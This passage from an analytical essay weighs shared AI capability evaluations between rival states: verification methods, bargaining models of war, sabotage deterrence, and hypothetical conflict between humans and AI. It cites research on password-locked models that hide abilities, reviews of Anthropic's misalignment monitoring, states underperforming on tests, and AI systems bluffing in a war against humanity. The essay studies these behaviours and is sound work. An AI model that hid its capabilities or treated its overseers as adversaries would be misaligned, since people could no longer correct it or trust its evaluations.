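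The inspector fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors. The host has secretly preloaded each detector with an agreed total minus the count a real warhead would add. If the total is 1,000 and 300 neutrons would reach a certain detector through a real warhead, the host preloads it with 700. A real warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image that contains no information about the design. A fake leaves some counts too high or too low. The host can't preload the detectors to suit a fake, because the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object being tested.

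Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built and tested a version of this system in 2016, using patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics that anyone could tamper with. The system distinguished the correct pattern from altered ones. The trial showed that the physics works, but not that two governments would accept the method for real weapons.

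An information barrier for AI would run A's model on an agreed test and tell B only whether the score was above a threshold. In the offer model with two types, that is all B needs, because it only chooses between a high and a low offer. The barrier could also solve the problem in the example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, where inspectors who measure A's strength can't avoid finding its weak point.

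But the warhead method depends on a reference object that B can trust to be genuine. B can use a missile that A has deployed, which very probably carries a real warhead, while B has no comparable way to identify A's best AI model.

### Outsiders with confidential access

A third party that both rivals trust could study A's model in private and tell B only its conclusions. AI companies already allow outsiders to do something like this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed from the report nothing important to its conclusions.

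Outside reviewers can catch mistakes as well as lies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of newer evidence, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

Confidential access can also change a reviewer's mind. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They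 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public version would probably have overestimated Anthropic's safeguards. This review was about safety rather than capability, but a government could just as easily publish a flattering selection of test results. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal report, so they would not have seen anything Anthropic had also left out of it.

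Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Anthropic was more protective in November, after giving METR much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

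Anthropic made heavy cuts to METR's accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It said it did this to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Readers had to take more on trust than before, even though METR itself knew more.

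That arrangement is reasonable when readers trust METR. China's government would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit that needs American companies' permission to see anything. Two rivals could set up a new organisation together, but it would hold both sides' secrets and be an obvious target for spies. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq, so governments have good reason to worry about this.

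### Testing together

In joint testing, each government sends its own experts. The two sides agree on the tasks, A's staff run the model, and B's experts watch and suggest ways to improve its performance. The American and British AI institutes did a version of this in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They later ran exercises with other members of an international network of institutes, whose founding members did not include China. These governments were allies, so none had to plan for a partner that wanted to deceive it.

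Joint testing is the best of these methods for ensuring a thorough search for a model's abilities, because B's experts have every reason to look for any that A might be hiding. Prompts alone may not reveal them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability without the password.

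A could let B's experts do this kind of training on computers inside a sealed room and delete the altered model afterwards. But the experts would leave knowing which methods worked, and could use them on B's own models. B's choice of tasks would also suggest to A which attacks B feared most.

### Sealed computers and mathematical proofs

Secure hardware lets B rely on a chip instead of a person, through a process called *attestation*. When a computer starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. B compares the fingerprint with the one both sides agreed on. If they match, the computer can run the test in a protected part of its memory, sign the score and release nothing else.

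Companies already use attestation to protect customers' data. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that Google's Private AI Compute checks a machine's fingerprint against reference values before giving the machine the credentials it needs. Attestation is harder to rely on between rivals because A would have the computer in its own building and could tamper with it. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a computer's memory to steal secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD chips. With such a key, A could sign any score it liked. B also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in A's country.

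B can check a cryptographic proof without trusting the computer that produced it. A first publishes a *commitment*, a short string of data that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For each answer, A then produces a proof that the committed model generated it, and B checks the proof on its own computer. If A used a different model, its chance of producing a valid proof is negligible.

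Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for large models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the method to a DeepSeek model, with a proof that stays the same size however long the calculation is. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) offers a faster alternative with weaker guarantees. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it took about a fifteenth as long as the best zero-knowledge method.

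In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that it built with university and industry cryptographers. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time:

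| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once |
| Producing proofs on one H100 chip | About 110 tokens (word fragments) a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Computing needed, compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times as much |

If the same overhead applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, proving every answer in one of its $168 runs on AISI's Zero Energy network would cost roughly $12,000 to $16,000, which a government could afford.

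A could also prove only a sample of the model's answers. It would first commit to all of them, and B would then choose some at random for A to prove. If A had faked 10 per cent of 1,000 answers, 30 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one fake, and the whole process would take only three or four times as much computation as a normal run. But if the result depended on a single faked answer, the same 30 checks would have only a 3 per cent chance of catching it.

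B wouldn't have to trust Anthropic's software. The code is public, and the team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol works. But Pogorelec says the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all match, so B's experts would need to check this themselves.

The larger limitation is that the proof only links a model to an answer. B also needs to know that A didn't rig the simulated network's responses to the model's actions. B could run the network itself, or A could prove that part of the calculation too. If B sees the full text of the exchange, it also learns how A gets the best performance from its model. A could avoid this by proving that an agreed grading program gives the hidden answers a certain score, but that would take even more computing.

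Even then, A could commit to a model it had trained to do badly, and every proof would still be valid. Attestation has the same weakness. Rivals would probably have to combine methods, for example by letting B's experts work on the model in a sealed room and using proofs to confirm that it was the one A committed to.

### A mediator who tells each side less

All these methods aim to give B a true answer. *Mediation and Peace* (2015), by the economists Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, shows that a mediator can sometimes prevent more wars by withholding some of what it knows.

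Suppose A and B are each strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and each knows only its own strength. Equally matched sides are equally likely to win, a strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 to a strong side if its rival is weak, and 0.4 if its rival is also strong.

In open talks, both sides announce their strength and then try to settle. A strong side facing a weak one insists on 0.7, which gives weak sides a reason to claim to be strong. Only the danger that their rival will claim the same and the talks will end in war deters them from lying. Both sides are strong in 36 of every 100 crises, and war has to follow in 30 of those 36 to make lying unattractive.

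A mediator can hear each side in private and then recommend a division, which either side can refuse.

| True situation | Crises in 100 | What the mediator does |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 16 | Recommends an even split |
| One strong, one weak | 48 | Recommends 0.7 for the strong side in 32 and an even split in 16 |
| Both strong | 36 | Recommends an even split in 16 and lets the talks fail in 20 |

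When the mediator recommends an even split, a strong side can't tell whether its rival is weak. Given the mediator's policy, the chance that the rival is strong is two in three, so fighting is worth (2/3 × 0.4) + (1/3 × 0.7) = 0.5. That is no better than the even split, so the strong side accepts. Because a strong side now sometimes gets only half from a weak one, a weak side gains less by pretending to be strong, and fewer wars are needed to discourage it. War breaks out in 20 of the 100 crises instead of 30.

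Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator of this kind, who can't enforce anything, does as well as an arbitrator who can. The mediator improves on open talks when the conflict is intense or the sides' strength is very uncertain. In this example, the mediator helps only if the probability that each side is strong is between one half and two thirds. Below that range, the mediator does no better than open talks, and above it, both sides would accept an even split without any talks.

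The mediator has to be willing to leave 20 crises without a deal, even though it knows that both sides are strong and could share the prize. If it always found them a deal, weak sides would start to lie about their strength. A shared evaluation could remove this problem by letting the mediator test both sides' AI systems instead of taking their word. Neither side could then lie, and the mediator could recommend an acceptable split every time.

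### When the answer gives away the secret

An information barrier can hide everything except the answer, but the answer alone may help B. Suppose B is confident that it would win a war, but a trusted tester reports that its chances are much worse than it thought. If the likely explanation is a flaw in B's own computer systems, B can start looking for it.

For example, suppose A would win a war against B 20 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of the time if it has found a serious flaw in B's military network. B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that A has found one. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. B would lose 0.05 by searching its network, and the search would find and repair any flaw 60 per cent of the time.

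Without a test, B doesn't search. It offers A 0.1, which leads to war if A has the flaw. In that case, a successful search would raise B's payoff from 0.3 to 0.9, but the average gain from searching is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, less than the payoff B would give up to search.

Now the tester reports that A is strong, without saying why. B would have to offer 0.5 to keep the peace. If B first searches for the flaw and finds it, B can offer 0.1. Searching lowers B's offer by an average of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so B searches.

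A could have expected 0.5 from war but now gets an average of only 0.26. Its chance of winning has fallen by an average of 0.24, more than the 0.2 that a settlement saves, so even the whole saving wouldn't compensate A. It does better by refusing the test and fighting, even though the tester would have revealed no details about the flaw.

A and B could respond by signing a treaty, before anyone sees the result, that sets a division of the prize for every possible score. B might still find the flaw afterwards, but it would already have agreed to the terms. This works best if B hands over what it owes at once and can't take it back. If the settlement requires years of payments or restraint, B could repair its network and then demand new terms.

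B may also refuse to sign. If B is sure of its strength, it might offer fixed terms based on its own estimate and ask why A wants a test so badly. A has more to gain from a test if it has a secret advantage, so proposing a test gives B a clue. Regular tests on fixed dates would avoid this, as long as the two sides started them before either had much to hide.

The mediator could also make the answer harder to interpret. A might be strong because it has found a flaw, or because it has better drones, more chips or a new ally. If B thought there was only a one in five chance that a flaw explained the result, its expected saving from a search would fall to 0.048, just below the cost of searching. A single score that combines many kinds of strength therefore reveals less than a separate score for hacking. But it would also be less useful if B wanted to check the tester's reasoning.

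The objection is much weaker if A can keep finding flaws than if it relies on one particular flaw. The test result also changes little if B is already searching its own networks. A secret that A can use only once, against a rival that isn't looking for it, is the hardest to protect.

### The model that A doesn't declare

None of this rules out a stronger model that A has never mentioned. A valid proof about one model is no evidence about others, and a third party can search only where A lets it. On 15 July 2026, only Anthropic could use its most capable model, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, according to the company's *Risk Report* (2026). METR could take that model into account because Anthropic chose to describe it.

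Monitoring computing power is the most promising way to search for such a model, because training a leading one takes many chips. Manufacturers would report who bought their chips, inspectors would count the chips in large data centres, and A would declare what each centre was doing. If the declared work used nearly all of the capacity, little would be left for secret training.

The easier part is checking how much computing went into training a model. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that many AI rules already depend on this amount, but regulators have to accept developers' own figures because nobody has a technical method of checking them. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could provide one.

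Inspectors who recalculate a sample of the work may also get slightly different results from A's, even when the calculation is the same, because computers round numbers. A could use these differences to disguise extra work. Statistical checks can limit how much A hides this way but can't prevent it entirely. A could run its models so that the results always match exactly, but this slowed models by about 20 per cent in a 2025 demonstration by the company Thinking Machines Lab.

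Hidden chips also become more useful over time. Suppose A's declared model took 100 days to train on all its chips, and inspectors have missed a tenth of them. Training the same model on the hidden chips would take 1,000 days. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, the hidden chips could train an equally good model in 125 days. The declared models would have improved by then too, so the hidden chips alone would probably not put A ahead. They would matter more if A had agreed to stop training larger models.

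Even a perfect count of the chips wouldn't reveal a model that A had finished before the monitoring began. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A could keep it there, submit a weaker model for testing, and load the better one onto its declared chips when the war started.

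## Would shared evaluations lower the risk of war between states?

Two states that hide their best AI models can easily misjudge which of them is stronger. Suppose they are equally good at AI, and each keeps new models secret for six months before releasing them. Each compares its own newest model with the newest one its rival has released. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, time horizons grow about threefold in six months, so each state would think its best model has about three times the time horizon of its rival's. A careful government would assume that its rival has secret models too, but it would have to guess how good they are.

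Satellites are less useful for judging AI than for counting missile silos, because they can show how big a data centre is but not what it is computing. Private companies build most of the leading models, so a government may not know exactly what its own side has. Armed forces have used AI in recent wars, but the United States and China have never fought each other with it, so neither knows how well its systems would perform against the other's.

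The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is more dangerous than the power of AI itself. Kreps's essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Kreps thinks the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when states know it is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. Kreps compares this with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

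Kreps's remedy is to get through this period quickly and with moderate openness. Companies and governments would publish evaluations and some information about their models and computing power, but keep their designs and data secret. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage.

Fearon's 1995 paper gives a reason to doubt that hidden strength often causes wars. If it did, leaders in a crisis should take a rival's firmness as a sign that the rival may be stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often changed their minds about a rival's resolve. Hidden strength may matter less than the theory suggests, or leaders may be bad at inferring it from a rival's behaviour. If the second explanation is right, leaders could learn something from a direct test that they would not learn from a crisis.

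### When a test shows a rival pulling ahead

The strongest argument against shared evaluations is that a test may show B that A is about to become much more powerful. B might then attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if the two sides agree about how strong each one is.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, A and B divide the same prize every year. A would win a war with probability p1 this year and with a higher probability, p2, from next year on. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good. Both sides care less about later years, so a share of next year's prize is worth δ times as much as the same share this year, where δ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1.

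The most A can offer B this year is the whole prize. From next year, A will demand p2 + cB(1 − δ), which leaves B just willing to accept. B does better by attacking now if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Owning the prize forever is then worth ten times as much as owning it for one year. Suppose also that each side would lose the equivalent of one year's prize in a war, or a tenth of its total value. The left side of the condition is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks.

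This is because fighting now is worth more to B than waiting. Fighting gives B an even chance of ten years' worth of the prize, which is worth 4 after subtracting the cost of the war. If B waits, it can get at most 1 this year. From next year on, A will leave it only a tenth of the annual prize, and those future shares are together worth 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9.

Both sides would prefer a fairer peace. If A gave B the whole prize this year and a third of it every year afterwards, B would get 4, the same as from fighting, and A would get 6 instead of the 4 it would get from war. But next year A could demand nine tenths and B would give in, so B has no reason to believe the promise. B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, and Fearon points out that this doesn't require B to expect an attack from A.

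Fearon thinks the fear of decline worked together with other causes, such as private information, to bring about war in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and this made them readier to risk a war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon's reading is more cautious than that of the historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom he quotes for the view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest."

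Whether B attacks depends heavily on how fast A rises. In the example, B attacks if A's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to more than about 0.57 within a year. But if A's chance climbs to 0.8 in five yearly steps of 0.06, B never has a reason to attack, because each year A can give B enough of the prize to make up for what B is about to lose. To do this, A has to give B most of the prize, 94 per cent in the first year and still 70 per cent in the fifth.

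This is a problem for Kreps's argument. Faster progress shortens the time rivals spend guessing, but it also makes each year's change in power larger. Kreps expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, A may not have time to compensate B in small steps.

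### Good news, bad news and the decision to test

A and B may both be unsure whether A's power will grow. Suppose A has started an AI project that will raise its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8 next year if the project works, and leave it unchanged if the project fails. Without more information, B attacks if it thinks the project has more than about a 22 per cent chance of working. A shared test this year would show both sides whether the project will work.

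| Chance that A's project works | Risk of war without a test | Risk of war with a test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

If the project has a 30 per cent chance of working, B is already frightened enough to attack, so a test showing that the project will fail prevents a war. At 20 per cent, B would have waited, but a test showing that the project will work causes a war. A test is therefore most useful when rivals overestimate the threat and most dangerous when they underestimate it.

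Keeping B ignorant does not reliably keep the peace, because spies might discover what B has not been told. B would also regret the peace if the project worked and B learned this only next year, because A would already be too strong to attack and B would have to accept a tenth of the prize.

Some people expect that the first state to build *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, will gain overwhelming power. If they are right, p2 might be close to 1, and that state could break any earlier treaty because no other country could punish it. Common knowledge of what AI can do would help rivals agree about their present strength, but it would not make the future winner's promises more believable.

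### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

One response is for B to threaten to stop A's rise by force. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines one such proposal, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the proposal, if one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert operations or cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to bombing data centres. The threat is meant to deter any state from trying.

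In the bargaining model, the threat of sabotage keeps p2 close to p1. A doesn't have to promise to use its future strength kindly, because B won't let it become that strong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It also states that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

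More information should therefore help MAIM, at least if it lets B tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to be able to make this distinction so that they don't attack data centres that only run consumer services. According to AI Frontiers, states probably couldn't do this accurately and in time.

Intelligence agencies can watch chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to AI progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones and surprised senior American officials. The next breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to confirm it. AI development is also spread across many laboratories, and an agency that spies on them to gauge their progress might also steal their methods.

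Even good spies would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 large computing projects are secret attempts at superintelligence. B's spies flag 9 of the 10, but they also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 990. That makes about 50 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so roughly five alarms in six are false. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China was preparing a national cloud computing service.

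Letting B test a system that alarms it could prevent some needless attacks. But a capability evaluation measures a model that already exists, while B wants to know what the project will produce. If a model's abilities improve suddenly during training, a test that finds it harmless in March may not predict what it can do in June.

The threat of sabotage also gives A a reason to look weak. AI Frontiers suggests that a state might spread false information to make its progress seem slower. Such a state might underperform on a shared test for the same reason, so B might distrust any reassuring result.

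IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, China would then resort to sabotage, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Evaluations could provide evidence for or against the first claim, but the other two are mostly about resolve, which no test of an AI model measures.

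Better security could make the arrangement less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. If a test then revealed a breakthrough, B would have to either accept it or start an open war.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse three scenarios for RAND and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, the most dangerous test result may be one that shows a follower catching up, because the leader would then be in B's position, about to lose its advantage.

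Nuclear weapons are one reason to expect restraint. Fearon argues that AGI is very unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to provide a perfect defence against them. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. The target could also respond with decoys, better-hidden submarines or bombs smuggled into the attacker's country. North Korea has only 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

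Nuclear weapons make a preventive war less attractive in two ways. First, an AI leader gains less from its new strength if it still can't conquer a nuclear rival, so p2 may not rise far. Second, nuclear war would be enormously destructive. In the earlier example, B would rather give up the whole prize from next year on than fight a war in which it lost the equivalent of more than four years of the prize.

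Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its conventional forces are weaker. Shared evaluations would then matter less than in a conventional conflict, because governments would learn little from them about how much risk the other side will accept.

Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, however. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. B's leaders might start with something much smaller than a war, such as hacking a data centre or bribing an employee, and hope that A never finds out who did it. Such attacks are harder to deter than missile strikes, and Mueller warns that a small conflict can grow into a large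 one.

A series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI supports the point about beliefs (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. They were discussing an imaginary situation, so real leaders with more to lose might be more careful.

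The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's work on preventive attack that a government may be more tempted to attack a rival's project if it believes AI will soon be very powerful. This is awkward for people who hold that belief, because they usually want governments to share it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

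Mueller advises a state that is leading the race to AGI not to exaggerate what AGI could do in a war. This may be difficult, because companies make large claims to attract investors, and those claims get more attention than the government's. An independent evaluation could help if it showed that AI was less useful to an army than companies claim, but it would have the opposite effect if it showed that they were right.

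### What governments do now

Governments already test their rivals' public models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

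CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek's models without China's consent because DeepSeek had published their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, or train it further to look for hidden abilities. Testing these models gives the United States a solid minimum estimate of what Chinese developers can do, but much weaker evidence about any models that Chinese companies or the Chinese army might be keeping private.

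China can't study the leading American models as closely as the United States can study Chinese ones. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, as AI Frontiers notes, but the strongest American models are mostly available only through their developers' services. A Chinese tester can send these models questions, but usually has to work with the safeguards switched on and can't retrain the models freely. These restrictions also make it easier for an American company to conceal something its model can do.

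A test that one government runs alone is also not a shared evaluation for the purposes of bargaining. Chinese officials might distrust CAISI's report, though they could check some of its scores by repeating the tests on DeepSeek's models.

Allied governments have gone further in working together. In July 2025, the international network of AI institutes completed its third joint testing exercise. The participants tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how well the agents performed cyber tasks. They mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the exercise served more as practice in running the same test in several countries than as a comparison of national strength. Rivals would need the same skill, since each could otherwise blame an unwelcome result on the other's way of testing.

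Official contact between the United States and China has been much more limited. Their diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement included a way for each side to check what the other was doing. The Shenzhen declaration of 2026 left AI out.

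On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, the compact could bring the main rivals into the same discussion. The independent checks might one day include capability tests, but checking that a company handles its models safely is different from telling a rival how powerful they are.

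In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on arms control placed AI in the "dead zone", suggest a more limited kind of openness. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The agreement would help rivals see where military AI is in use without showing how well it works. That would make it easier to accept than a shared evaluation, but less useful for settling a disagreement about p.

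Rivals would learn much more from tests of unreleased models, but each side would have to agree to them. The danger of a preventive attack is also greatest with these tests, because they show B what A may be able to do in a few months, while B still has time to stop it. Tests of public models mostly show what A can already do.

### When sharing would make war less likely

Rivals would do best to start regular shared evaluations while they are roughly level and neither expects a breakthrough. Frequent tests would reveal a rival's rise in smaller steps, so each side could adjust its demands gradually. This wouldn't help if the technology advanced in one large jump. Shared evaluations would also be hard to start once one side was ahead, since the leader might not want its rival to learn how little time it had left to act.

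If a test is likely to show A pulling ahead, A needs to offer B something more reliable than a promise. Fearon notes that when one great power gained territory in nineteenth-century Europe, the others expected compensation, which reduced their incentive to attack. A could similarly share some of its AI technology. In the numerical example, if this limited A's chance of winning to 0.56 instead of 0.8, B would no longer gain from attacking. A would get 6 from peace and 4 from war, so it would do better by giving away most of its coming advantage.

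A could also try to build an AI that refused to help its own government dominate other countries. B would then need evidence about the AI's tendencies as well as its abilities, and would have to believe that A couldn't retrain it. Mueller mentions that A could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack so that B could punish A later, but doubts that this would be easy in the United States, where the many private companies that own the infrastructure would have to accept the danger.

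Resilience, by contrast, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the AI race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances to the other side.

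Resilience would make it safer for A to reveal its progress. In the example, stopping A's rise would be worth 2.7 years of the prize to B. If B would lose half a year's prize to retaliation, it would gain from attempting sabotage if the chance of success were above about 19 per cent, unless A offered it something in return for holding off. Spare data centres and good security could bring the chance below that. But B would still face a much stronger A next year, and might prefer a full-scale war to sabotage that was likely to fail.

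A therefore can't rely on resilience alone if a test shows that its power will rise sharply. It would also have to give B some lasting protection against that power before the rise was complete. A copy of an AI model would be more convincing than a treaty, because A couldn't easily take it back. But B could also use the model to improve its own weapons, attack a third country, or overtake A.

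## Would they lower the risk of conflict between humans and AI systems?

When two states are rivals, each owns its AI systems. In Goldstein's account of a war between humans and AI, A is an AI system or a group of them, B is humanity, and they compete for resources such as energy and computing power. The war could also be a rebellion or a guerrilla campaign inside an existing country.

Goldstein's argument applies to AI systems that have goals that conflict with humans' goals, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. No current system meets all three conditions. The paper gives reasons to expect conflicting goals, mainly that nobody knows how to train them out reliably, but its argument about war applies only if they exist. If developers learn to train them out, humans and AI systems may have nothing to bargain over.

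### Why the two sides might disagree about who would win

Estimating who would win a conflict between humans and AI systems would be even harder than in a war between states. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of territory, and germs and poison gas don't harm computers. An AI system might also make decisions in nanoseconds, and nobody knows how much of an advantage that would be. Developers can't look up how a system would fight, because its plans emerge from training and nobody writes them down.

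Even if humans and AI systems had no idea who would win a conflict, they could still settle, because each side might put its chances at about even. Goldstein therefore adds three reasons why their estimates might be incompatible: the two sides may reason differently from the same evidence, humans may be overconfident, and both sides may bluff.

Different reasoning is a problem because two rational sides can be sure of reaching the same conclusion only if they start from the same prior beliefs. When two states bargain, both at least have human leaders. Goldstein proposes designing AI systems that analyse data much as people do, though such systems might also copy human mistakes. Both sides could also predict the results of small contests, such as hacking exercises, and track how accurate each side's predictions were. This would give each side some reason to take the other's forecasts seriously,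 even if neither understood how the other had made them.

Human overconfidence may be harder to fix. Goldstein expects many people to keep seeing AI systems as docile tools even after they become capable opponents, and these people would therefore put humanity's chance of winning at 1. If each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, they would insist on at least 0.9 of the prize. That would leave an AI system with at most 0.1, so it would rather fight if it put its own chance of winning above 0.2.

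A test could correct this if people are very confident but not certain. In the offer model with its original numbers, B makes the high offer only if it puts the probability that A is strong above two thirds. If B starts at 2 per cent, one "strong" result from a test that is right 90 per cent of the time raises its belief to about 16 per cent. A second, independent "strong" result raises it to 62 per cent, and a third to 94 per cent, which is enough to change B's offer. If B starts at exactly zero, no number of test results will raise its belief.

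Goldstein proposes better benchmarks for the abilities that matter in a war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. All three would improve human estimates, but the AI system has to revise its estimate too. A war game that generals play in secret could widen the gap between the two sides' estimates if it gave the generals good reasons to be more confident and the AI system never learned those reasons.

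Better measurement also wouldn't do much to limit a war once it had started. Goldstein models the choice to limit a war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

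Human enemies often manage this by relying on obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians to protect, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating new lines, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. That would be an extraordinary concession to base on a theory, but the lack of obvious lines seems to be a real problem.

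### What humans would have to reveal

In a shared evaluation between states, each side can ask to test the other. Humans already test AI systems without being tested by them, so an AI system may have to guess how well humans could defend themselves, whether they intend to shut it down, and whether they keep their promises.

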